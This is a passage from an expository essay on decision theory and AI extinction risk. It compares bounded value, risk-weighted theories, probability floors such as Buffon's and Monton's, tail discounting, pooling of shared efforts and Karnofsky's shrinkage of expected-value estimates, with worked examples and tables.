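This result depends on confidence that the future will be long. Suppose there is a 1% chance that humanity will die out early anyway, after only 10^10 lives. In that short future the world is far below its limit, so each life counts for much more, and extinction's lead over the certain harm falls from 2,200 times to 11 times. If the chance of a short future is above about 10%, the certain harm ranks first.

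Bounding value can also let a very unlikely possibility determine which policy is better. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy theory that the past was terrible. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if, as is almost certain, the past was good. Another would benefit only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory were true. If value is bounded, the second policy can be better, because an extra benefit adds very little value in a world that has already had so much good.

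### Past populations and distant galaxies

If the limit applies to the whole world, it presumably covers people who have already lived and any civilisations in other galaxies. Whether including them changes the ranking depends on the formula. With the exponential form, a fixed background population shrinks the value of every future life by the same factor, so the ratio between two hazards stays the same. With another simple bounded formula, N / (N + k), the ratio can change. The table shows the factor by which extinction outweighs the certain harm under each formula, using the same k and the same trillion future lives.

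| Background population | 1 − exp(−N/k) | N / (N + k) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,200 | 11 |
| 117 billion (everyone born so far) | 2,200 | 5.6 |
| 10^15 | 2,200 | 1 |

If the background population is huge, even a trillion lives change the total only slightly. The second curve is almost straight over such a small range, so it produces the same tie as the linear calculation. Ranking AI hazards with this formula would therefore require knowing how many aliens there are.

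The exponential form keeps the order, but it implies that with 10^15 lives elsewhere, nothing that happens on Earth has more than a negligible effect on the world's value. Beckstead's asteroid story makes this kind of result hard to accept.

Beckstead and Thomas show that timidity can produce an even stranger result when the background is uncertain. Suppose the same random event determines both whether a distant galaxy fills with people and whether your project succeeds. Your project would then add lives only when the world already had plenty of people. A rival project that works in other circumstances could be at least as good, even with a trillionth of the probability of success and a trillionth of the lives. That could happen with the exponential form too.

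### Does badness have a limit?

The exponential form limits how good an outcome can be but not how bad. If a future contained 10^12 lives, each as bad as a good life is good, N would be −10^12. With k at 10^11, the value of that future would be 1 − exp(10), or about −22,000. It would be about 22,000 times as bad as a good future of the same size is good, so a 1 in 22,000 chance of it would make extinction no worse than survival. If value were linear in N, the chance would have to be one half.

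Russell traces this to the requirement that a fixed background population shouldn't change how we rank gambles. If people prefer a sure moderate gain to a gamble on larger gains, they must still prefer it when every outcome is worse by the same amount. The curve must then keep getting steeper as outcomes get worse. Russell proves that, given several other plausible assumptions, this requirement leads to recklessness about good outcomes, bad outcomes or both.

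A lower limit would avoid this but is harder to believe than an upper one, since twice as much suffering still seems about twice as bad. It also encourages gambling when things are going badly, because near the limit a slightly better chance of escape matters far more than making the worst case worse.

Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, finds that when value depends on the sum of people's well-being but has a limit, a bounded theory can favour an option that is better for no one and worse for some. Suppose a million people can either have 50 more good years each for sure, or take a single coin flip that gives all of them 110 years each or no more years. If well-being is proportional to years, the coin flip is better for each person, since it gives them 55 years on average. But if the value of the total follows the exponential form, with k at 50 million years, the sure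 option scores 0.63 and the coin flip 0.44.

This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that morality should follow what is good for each person. But many people would refuse to stake a million lives on one coin flip, even if they would accept a million separate flips with one life at stake in each. Extinction risk is a shared gamble, like the single flip, so some people may see Kosonen's result as a reason for a bound.

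### How much extinction risk is growth worth?

Economists often limit how much satisfaction one person can get from consumption, but not the number of people. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk people should accept for faster growth. A year of life for an average American is worth about six times what that person consumes in a year. With logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction, so satisfaction has no limit, whereas with bounded utility it levels off. In Jones's standard bounded case, satisfaction is 6 today and cannot exceed 7, even with infinite wealth.

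In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% annual chance of killing everyone. With logarithmic utility, people should run the AI for 40 years. Consumption then rises 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction is about one in three. With bounded utility, they should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is 57% higher and the total risk is 4%. If the annual risk is 2%, they should never start the AI under either utility function.

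His second model has a single risk at launch and compares growth of 10% a year with the usual 2%. The table gives the highest risk worth taking. Curvature (γ) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

| Utility | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost logarithmic (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Bounded (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
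| More sharply bounded (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With logarithmic utility, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction, which Jones finds unappealing. A bound on utility makes people more cautious because it limits what they can gain from AI without reducing what they can lose. The 3% chance of extinction that the tournament specialists estimated would be acceptable in exchange for 10% growth if γ is 2, but not if γ is 3. The answer therefore depends on γ, which economists usually estimate from choices about money that don't put anyone's survival at stake.

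This caution weakens if AI also halves the death rate. The last column shows that a risk of more than one in four then becomes acceptable even with sharply bounded utility, because the bound applies to consumption and not to longer lives. Giving more weight to the future can widen the gap between the results with and without these health gains. When Jones lowers the discount rate and keeps γ at 2, the highest acceptable risk for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1% without the health gains but rises from 30% to 91% with them. He keeps the birth rate fixed, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster permanently, and the total value of all those lives has no limit.

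Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. He acknowledges that many people don't see these as equivalent and that their view could justify more caution. One way to express that view is to limit the value assigned to the whole world.

### Risk aversion and the worst future

People can also be cautious without limiting how much an outcome can count. Given a choice between 30 extra years of healthy life for sure and an even chance of 100 or none, many people would reasonably take the 30, although the gamble's average is 50. Risk-weighted theories allow for this by giving more weight to the worse outcomes. One simple version squares the probability of doing better than the worst case. The gamble then counts as 0.5² × 100 = 25 years, which is less than 30.

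This does not prevent recklessness, because a large enough prize can still outweigh any sure gain. Its effect on extinction's rank depends on the other possible outcomes. If extinction is the worst of them, a one-in-a-million chance of it leaves a 0.999999 chance of survival, which becomes about 0.999998 when squared. This doubles the weight given to extinction, so it ties with the certain harm if it counts as a loss of 500 billion lives instead of 1 trillion.

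The effect can reverse if the future might be worse than extinction. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, considers four futures and measures their value in years of extremely happy life.

| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10^11 | About 99% |
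| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1% |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million |

A donor can support the Happy Future Fund, which lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, or the Quiet End Foundation, which raises the chance of a painless extinction by the same amount. (Pettigrew writes "one in ten thousand", but his formulas use 1 in 100,000.) The chances of the other three futures rise or fall in proportion. The Happy Future Fund has the higher expected value, adding about 1 billion happy years, because the long happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one.

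Squaring the probabilities makes the Quiet End Foundation the best choice, with a gain equivalent to about 18 million happy years. The 1 in 100,000 chance of the best future now counts as 1 in 10 billion, while the 1 in 10 million chance of the worst counts as 2 in 10 million. Any power above about 1.4 also puts the foundation first. Someone who follows a rule of this form and prefers the 30 sure years in the earlier example must use a power above 1.7.

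Pettigrew gives two reasons why this might matter morally. People may have to use the same attitude to risk in moral choices as in their own lives, or respect the attitudes of everyone their choice affects, most of whom are risk-averse. He does not conclude that anyone should hasten extinction. Many readers will take the result as evidence against the underlying theory of value, but he remains agnostic.

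The second reason is difficult to apply to the far future. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* points out that present choices affect which people will exist and what attitudes to risk they will have, so there is no fixed set of attitudes to respect. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* adds that nobody has found a principle for combining people's interests that respects their attitudes to risk when the population is fixed and also works when its size can change. The first reason avoids these problems, but it extends a habit people show with coin flips to chances of 1 in 10 million, where there is little reason to expect the same simple rule to hold.

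Even very risk-averse people could try to prevent the miserable future directly, as *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* also argues. In Pettigrew's example, the Quiet End Foundation removes only about a hundred-thousandth of the chance of that future. A project that removed the same fraction by making lasting tyranny less likely would do slightly more good under the squaring rule, without ending humanity.

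## Does ignoring very small probabilities remove AI extinction from the ranking?

A limit on value restricts how much extinction can count, while a probability floor treats every probability below some threshold as zero. If the floor is above one in a million, the extinction risk in the three-hazard example has an expected loss of zero, whether 8 billion or 10^52 lives are at stake.

### Where to put the floor

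In a letter of 1714, the Swiss mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed ignoring small probabilities. He wanted to explain why nobody would pay a fortune to play the St Petersburg game, although its expected prize is infinite. He wrote, in a passage that Kosonen quotes, that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls". He also saw that someone would have to decide which probabilities are small enough to ignore.

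Later writers suggested specific thresholds. The French naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, because reasonable men of that age don't worry about it. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between the chances that a 47-year-old and a 37-year-old would die within 24 hours, because he thought nobody would worry about it.

Some philosophers have revived the idea. In *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* (2014), Nicholas Smith argues that rational people need not consider outcomes of arbitrarily low probability. He was trying to solve the Pasadena game, whose expected value depends on the order in which one adds up the possible prizes. Bradley Monton went further in 2019, arguing that people should ignore such outcomes. He sets his own threshold at about 1 in 2 quadrillion because he treats 50 tails in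 a row from a fair coin as something that won't happen.

With 10^16 future lives at stake, these floors have the following effects on a one-in-a-million chance of extinction:

| Floor | Proposed by | Expected loss from extinction (lives) | Rank of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Buffon | 0 | Last |
| 1 in 144,768 | Condorcet | 0 | Last |
| 1 in 2 quadrillion | Monton | 10 billion | First |

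The certain harm (100%) and the disaster (2%) are above all three probability floors. Buffon's floor is 200 billion times as high as Monton's, and Monton thinks the right number is subjective, within reason. Two people who agree on every fact and value could therefore choose different floors and rank the hazards in opposite orders.

Buffon's number also refers to a single day, and anyone who proposes a floor has to say what period it covers. A man who faces a 1 in 10,000 chance of death every day has a 3.6% chance of dying within a year, which is too high to ignore. The tournament superforecasters gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing extinction by 2100. That is 38 times Buffon's floor, but spread evenly over 78 years it comes to about 1 in 7.5 million per day, far below the floor.

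Basing the threshold on how many similar gambles a person will face could make it less arbitrary. The forum post *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* ties the threshold to expected lifetime, so that someone who may die soon ignores more small probabilities than someone with decades ahead. The post fails to find a principled cut-off, and notes that the most convenient one would probably mean not wearing seat belts. This approach also suits extinction poorly, because extinction can happen to humanity only once and so can't be averaged over repeated gambles.

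### Floors in regulation

Regulators also use floors, called de minimis thresholds. *Why De Minimis?* (Adler 2007) lists several, including the 1 in 1 million lifetime cancer risk that US agencies use in many contexts, the 100-year flood and the 475-year earthquake. Some of these probabilities are not very small. A 475-year earthquake has about a 10% chance of happening in any 50-year period.

The cancer threshold applies to one person's risk, although it equals the probability of extinction in the three-hazard example. If a chemical gave each of 8 billion people a 1 in 1 million chance of fatal cancer, about 8,000 of them would almost certainly die. A 1 in 1 million chance of extinction gives each person the same chance of death and has the same expected death toll among people now alive. A threshold for individual risk therefore treats the two cases alike, and it doesn't count future people.

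Adler argues that perfectly rational policymakers would have no use for these cut-offs. Real policymakers have limited time and attention, so some cut-offs may be worth having, but Adler thinks it is unclear which ones, or how to find out. Limited time and attention best justify a cut-off when the analysis would cost more than the risk it might uncover. The justification is much weaker for extinction, because a few years of analysts' salaries are small compared with 8 billion lives.

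### One hazard or ten?

Suppose the floor is 5 in 10 million. Extinction, at one in a million, is above it, so its full expected loss of 10 billion lives counts. Now suppose AI could cause extinction in ten equally likely ways, such as an engineered virus, a nuclear war or the destruction of agriculture, and an analyst gives each its own row. Each row has a probability of 1 in 10 million, which is below the floor, so all ten score zero. Extinction falls from first place to last, although its total probability has not changed.

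An analyst could remove any hazard from the ranking by splitting it into enough versions that each is too unlikely to count. The disaster would drop out if it were split into more than 40,000 equally likely versions, and the certain harm if it were split into more than 2 million. This is a practical problem for AI extinction, because real lists of AI risks, such as the one Saeri and colleagues used, already spread it over several categories.

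Kosonen's example of excessive detail is extinction by an asteroid that strikes between 1 and 2 p.m. on 4 January 2055. It is hard to say what the right level of detail is. Grouping only outcomes that are exactly as good or bad as each other would still separate an extinction on one day from an extinction on the next, because the later one gives everyone an extra day of life. Grouping outcomes that are roughly equally bad would require another threshold, for how close in value they must be.

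Making the floor relative does not help either. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, considers a rule that ignores outcomes many times less probable than the most probable one. Unlike a fixed floor, this rule always leaves something to compare, but the result can still change when someone divides one likely outcome into many slightly different ones.

### Cutting off the tails

A better fix is tail discounting, which Beckstead and Thomas examine, as does Kosonen. Under this rule, we remove an option's worst outcomes until their total probability reaches the floor, do the same with its best outcomes, and compare options by the expected value of what remains. We use the removed outcomes only to break ties.

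Tail discounting avoids the grouping problem because dividing an outcome into smaller pieces doesn't change its place in the list. If extinction is the worst possible outcome and the floor is 5 in 10 million, tail discounting removes half of extinction's one-in-a-million probability. The expected loss falls from 10 billion lives to 5 billion, whether the analyst lists one route to extinction or ten.

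Tail discounting with Buffon's floor would remove the whole extinction risk only if worse outcomes had almost no probability. If a future full of misery is more probable than the floor, it fills the entire bottom tail, and extinction still counts. Kosonen thinks that futures worse than extinction and futures better than it both have a substantial probability. If so, tail discounting would keep even a very unlikely extinction in the ranking. This is a strange reason to keep it, because whether we may ignore the death of everyone would depend on how likely we think something even worse is.

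Cutting off the best outcomes may matter more, since they contain the astronomical numbers of future lives. At Buffon's floor, for example, tail discounting removes the 1 in 10,000 chance of 10^16 future lives that was enough to tie extinction with the certain harm.

Ignoring very small probabilities need not remove work on AI from the ranking. Kosonen uses Greaves and MacAskill's figures for the effects of donations to calculate how long humanity must be expected to last, without settling space or creating digital minds, for various projects to save more lives than bednets. With a steady population of 11 billion, the threshold is 265 years for preventing an AI catastrophe, about 900,000 years for preparing for pandemics, and around 600 million years for looking for asteroids. Humanity could expect to last 265 years even with a constant extinction risk of 0.38% a year. Excluding the largest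 futures as too improbable therefore weakens the case for asteroid surveys much more than the case for AI safety, provided the assumed 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe is about right.

### Cliffs, dominance and money pumps

Under any sharp probability floor, a tiny difference in probability can decide whether an outcome counts at all. Beckstead and Thomas compare creating 10^80 lives, at a probability a trillionth of a percent below the floor, with creating a single life at a probability very slightly above it. Tail discounting never ranks the 10^80 lives higher. Long shots just above the floor can also still dominate the ranking, which floors are supposed to prevent. If the floor is 1 in 100,000 and value has no limit, a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of a large enough prize still outweighs any sure gain. A vague floor might make the cutoff less abrupt, but people would then disagree about the cases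 where they most need an answer.

Risks below the floor all count the same. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, points out that people who exclude an unlikely state of the world become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a bad outcome and a far worse one at the same probability. Suppose a regulator with Buffon's floor must choose between two otherwise identical AI systems, one with a 1 in 20,000 chance of killing everyone and the other with a 1 in 20 billion chance. The floor gives the regulator no reason to choose the safer one.

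Using the ignored outcomes as tiebreakers solves that case, but not one that Kosonen describes. Humanity can last 1 billion years on Earth, and two space programmes might extend this:

| Programme | Chance of 2 billion years | Chance of 5 billion years | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 2% | 1 billion years |
| B | 4% | 1% | 1 billion years |

The two programmes give the same result except in one situation, with a 1% probability, where A gives 5 billion years and B gives 2 billion, so A is plainly better. But a floor just above 2% removes the chance of 5 billion years for both programmes. The remaining outcomes average 1.03 billion years for A and 1.04 billion for B, so B ranks higher, and there is no tie to break. Kosonen admits that a 2% floor is implausibly high, but the same reversal can happen with a lower one.

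Tail discounting can avoid such violations of dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if it is never worse and sometimes better. But it is still vulnerable to a money pump, a series of choices in which someone pays for something they could have had free. Suppose you use tail discounting with a threshold of 1 in 10,000, and a lottery offers two tickets. Ticket B pays $1,000 if you guess at least five of seven numbers correctly, a 1 in 1,000 chance. Ticket A pays $10 million if you guess all seven, a 1 in 1 million chance. You hold B, and if you get five numbers right, you may swap it for A before learning the other two.

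At that point A has a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning, which is above the floor, and A is worth $10,000 on average, so you would swap. Before the draw, planning to swap is the same as holding A, which is worthless under the floor, while B is worth $1. You would therefore pay, say, 50 cents to avoid being offered the swap, even though you could refuse it for free.

Kosonen considers several ways out, including resolute choice, which means making a plan and sticking to it. That saves the 50 cents, but you would have to turn down a ticket you value at ten times your own. Nobody is likely to use this scheme against a government. But officials could change their minds in a similar way without anyone exploiting them. They might ignore a very unlikely route to extinction until an early warning raises its probability, and by then have lost the cheapest chance to prevent it.

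### Risks that add up

Kosonen shows that a floor can't be combined with the principle that whatever is better in prospect for each person is better overall. In the example, a crowd celebrates by firing guns into the air. Each person's chance of being hit by a falling bullet is below the floor, so only the excitement counts and the shooting is better for each of them. But the crowd is so large that a bullet will almost certainly hit someone, which makes the shooting worse overall.

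Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, argue that this kind of accumulation creates a dilemma. If people apply the threshold to one risk at a time, they may ignore a person's certain death. Someone exposed to 20,000 mutually exclusive causes of death, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance, is certain to die, although every cause is below Buffon's threshold. If people instead apply the threshold to all the risks together, they need to know far more about those risks than ordinary people can. The risk researchers Aven and Seif replied that the principle is still useful in practice, a defence that Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) discuss in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*

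AI development could easily produce this pattern. Suppose companies release 1,000 powerful systems, each with an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of causing extinction. Every company could treat its own release as safe under Buffon's floor, but the total risk would be about 1%. Applying the floor only to the total avoids this mistake, but someone then has to estimate the total, and no single company has a reason to.

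Another defence of ignoring risks replaces the probability threshold with a kind of risk that doesn't depend on probability. Martin Smith introduces this "normic" risk in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* (2022). On his account, a risk is remote if the event would be abnormal and need a special explanation. Winning a fair lottery needs no special explanation, however long the odds, so a player isn't entitled to ignore that possibility. In *Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk* (2026), Smith argues that reinterpreting the account can partly answer the objection that risks add up.

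The normic account avoids arguments over whether to set the threshold at 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 2 quadrillion, but for AI extinction it probably replaces them with an argument about what is normal. A researcher who thinks very capable systems will pursue the wrong goals unless someone finds a way to prevent it would not regard a takeover as abnormal, but one who expects developers to notice and fix such faults would, and would want an explanation of what had gone wrong.

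### The chance of making a difference

A 5% chance of AI extinction passes any floor proposed above. But hardly anyone can change it much. A project that cuts the risk by one ten-millionth of its level has a difference-making probability of

0.05 × 0.0000001 = 5 × 10^-9, or 5 in a billion.

If a project has a 1 in 200 million chance of preventing extinction, that chance is 20,000 times smaller than Buffon's floor and 10 million times larger than Monton's. Without a floor, the project saves an expected 40 people now alive, or 50 million lives if extinction would also prevent 10^16 future ones. Under Buffon's floor, the chance counts as zero, so the project is worth nothing.

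To apply the floor here, Kosonen divides the possibilities into three groups: extinction happens whether or not the project goes ahead, it happens only if the project doesn't go ahead, or it doesn't happen either way. The project has value only in the second group, and the floor removes that group.

Which donations are ignored depends on the threshold. By Kosonen's figures, a $10,000 donation reduces the probability of extinction by 1 in 10 billion if it goes to AI safety, 1 in 50 trillion if it goes to pandemic preparation, and 1 in 33,000 trillion if it goes to asteroid detection. Buffon's threshold excludes all three, whereas Monton's excludes only asteroid detection. Someone who gave $200,000 to asteroid detection would meet Monton's threshold, but none of 20 people who gave $10,000 each would, even though their money would buy the same telescopes. The grouping problem therefore applies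 to donors as well as to routes to extinction.

Tarsney thinks this framing is mistaken. The project lowers the chance of extinction from 5% to 4.9999995%, and only the difference between those probabilities is tiny. He argues that people should care about how things turn out, not about how much they personally contributed. On this view, tail discounting gives no reason to reject the project, because a 5% chance of extinction is far too large to fit within the tail, and a reduction in it counts in full.

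He also notes that history may be so sensitive to small changes that every choice has a substantial chance of preventing a catastrophe and an almost equal chance of causing one. The project might prevent extinction with a probability of 2.0000005% and cause it with a probability of 2%. Its chance of making a difference would then easily pass Buffon's floor, though its net benefit would be the same as before. Whether the project passes a floor on difference-making would thus depend on how chaotic the world is, which seems irrelevant to whether the project is worthwhile.

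Tarsney constructs a rule, called quantile discounting, that ignores small differences in probability directly. It lines up the outcomes of two options from worst to best and compares them percentile by percentile. If one option is better at nearly every percentile, the rule ranks it higher, however much worse it is at the rest. This rule does rank any sure improvement above the 5-in-a-billion project.

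The drawback is that preferences can become circular. Suppose the rule ignores differences of up to 1 in 1,000, and a government can give everyone a slightly better year by raising the chance of extinction at the end of it by 1 in 1,000. People enjoy the better year whether or not extinction follows, so the trade is an improvement at 99.9% of percentiles and the rule recommends it. If the government could combine 1,000 such trades, the rule would recommend adding each in turn, even though together they would make extinction certain and everyone would prefer to have refused them all.

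Tarsney proves that any rule which always prefers some sure improvement to small enough shifts in probability will produce such circles, given the weak assumptions that outcomes can always be a little better or worse and that a certain better outcome beats a certain worse one. He doesn't rule out accepting the circles, since with a threshold of 1 in 10^15 each would take at least 10^15 steps. He suggests instead that people who dislike long shots have no settled preference between a sure gain and a tiny shift in probability. They may then choose the sure gain, as long as they refuse the last steps that would leave them worse off than when they began.

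### Voting and other shared efforts

Voting is a familiar case of acting on a tiny chance of making a difference. Suppose a vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a national election, and the better candidate would make 100 million people $100 better off each. The expected benefit of voting is then $1,000, which is well worth an hour. Under Buffon's floor, the chance is treated as zero, so the expected benefit is zero too. If all of that candidate's supporters reasoned this way and stayed home, the candidate would lose.

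Many people vote out of duty or loyalty, so their behaviour doesn't show that they reject floors. Such motives are less likely to explain the choice in Kosonen's asteroid example. An asteroid will almost certainly hit the Earth unless one of many defence systems stops it. If there were 100,000 systems, each with an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is more than 99%. A crew that applies Buffon's floor to its own chance won't fire, because firing has a small cost. If every crew does this, the asteroid will almost certainly hit and kill everyone.

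As a remedy, Kosonen proposes that people ask whether everyone facing the choice could together have a non-negligible chance of making a difference. This could be justified if people have a reason to do their part in what a group ought to do, or to follow the rule that would have the best results if everyone accepted it. Evidential decision theory, which recommends the act you would be most glad to learn you had done, can also support the proposal, because your choice is evidence of what similar people will choose.

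Pooling unlikely chances doesn't always raise the total probability. If a stranger promises magical rewards in return for money, a million people paying are no more likely to be rewarded than one, because every reward depends on whether the stranger has magical powers. In the asteroid case, each crew adds a separate chance. Many small AI grants that each fix a different fault resemble the asteroid defence systems. A thousand grants that all depend on the same one-in-a-billion theory are more like paying the stranger, and a probability floor could still exclude them.

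On Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions, the pooled chance for AI is 1 in 100,000, which is how much $1 billion of safety work lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe. Kosonen calls this chance non-negligible. It is just above Condorcet's floor but only a tenth of Buffon's. If the risk is 5% rather than the 0.1% Greaves and MacAskill assume, and $1 billion removes the same share of it, the pooled chance is 1 in 2,000, five times Buffon's floor.

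This remedy requires deciding whose choices to pool, and what to do when nobody knows how many people face a similar choice. If the pool includes beings on other planets who are trying to stop their own asteroids, what a crew on Earth should do could depend on how many such planets exist. If the pool excludes them and each planet has only one weak defence system, every crew may give up, even though at least one planet would probably have been saved if they had all tried.

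Kosonen concludes that floors don't defeat the case for working on existential risk. If pooling is acceptable, the collective chance is large enough to clear the floor. If it isn't, floors lead to disaster in cases like the asteroid and are implausible. Someone could still defend a floor as a personal rule of thumb, with an exception for shared efforts. That seems reasonable, but AI safety is a shared effort, so the exception would cover most of the work the floor was supposed to exclude.

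### When the small number may be wrong

People can also distrust a tiny probability because they doubt the calculation behind it. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this point in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), about safety assessments such as those for particle colliders. An argument that a disaster is very unlikely may rest on a false theory, a bad model or a slip in the arithmetic. The probability of disaster is therefore

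P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose an argument puts the chance of AI extinction at 1 in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction if it is, the possibility of error adds 1 in a million. The total is about 1,000 times the argument's figure.

This makes a floor as low as Monton's almost impossible to use on a hazard like AI. To place extinction below 1 in 2 quadrillion, an analyst would need an argument with practically no chance of a relevant mistake, and nobody has arguments that good about a new technology. A floor that low therefore excludes almost nothing. Raising it would exclude more, but a high floor excludes risks that people have good reason to take seriously.

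A weakness of the formula is that the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed is usually a guess. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, and there may be other reasons to think the danger is remote. Someone who used the formula carelessly could assign a probability of 1 in a million to almost any catastrophe, including absurd ones.

Errors also affect estimates for hazards and projects differently. When a hazard's estimated probability is already close to zero, allowing for mistakes mostly raises it, because a probability can't fall below zero. But doubt about a project's estimated benefit is no reason to increase the estimate, because the project could also do harm. If researchers expect their work to lower the risk of extinction by 5 in a billion, an error in their reasoning could mean that the work does much more good than they think, or that it raises the risk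 by speeding up a dangerous technology.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2011 that people should shrink such estimates. In *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally*, he treats a calculation of a project's value as a noisy measurement, to be combined with a prior, meaning what one would expect of such projects before seeing the calculation. If the prior and the errors both follow bell curves, with the prior centred on 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the adjusted value is

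estimate ÷ (1 + s²),

where s is the standard deviation of the error. An estimate of 10 with an error of 1 becomes 5. The same estimate with an error of 10 becomes 0.1. An estimate of 1,000 with an error of 1,000 becomes 0.001, so when the uncertainty grows along with the claim, a more spectacular claim ends up counting for less.

Karnofsky's method has an advantage over a floor because it has no sharp cutoff, and well-supported small probabilities keep most of their weight. An airline's estimate of the chance of a rare engine failure may rest on data from millions of flights, while an estimate that a grant will cut extinction risk by one ten-millionth may rest on one person's judgement. The method gives the second estimate less weight even if the probabilities are equal.

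However, the result depends heavily on the shape of the prior. A bell curve makes projects a million times better than usual practically impossible. If projects' effects instead vary by multiples rather than fixed amounts, as they may when some projects help thousands of times more people than others, the estimate shrinks much less. Suppose one standard deviation is a factor of 100, both for the spread among projects and for the error in the estimate. A project that appears 1 million times as good as a typical one then has a median estimate, after shrinkage, of 1,000 times as good.

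People also disagree about which projects are typical. Compared with what ordinary charities achieve, a claim to save 50 million expected lives looks like a mistake. Someone who already accepts that 10^16 future lives are at stake will reply that ordinary charities affect those lives too, so we should expect very large effects, both good and bad. On that view, Karnofsky's adjustment gives no reason to dismiss the size of the stakes, but the donor still needs evidence that the project lowers the risk rather than raising it.
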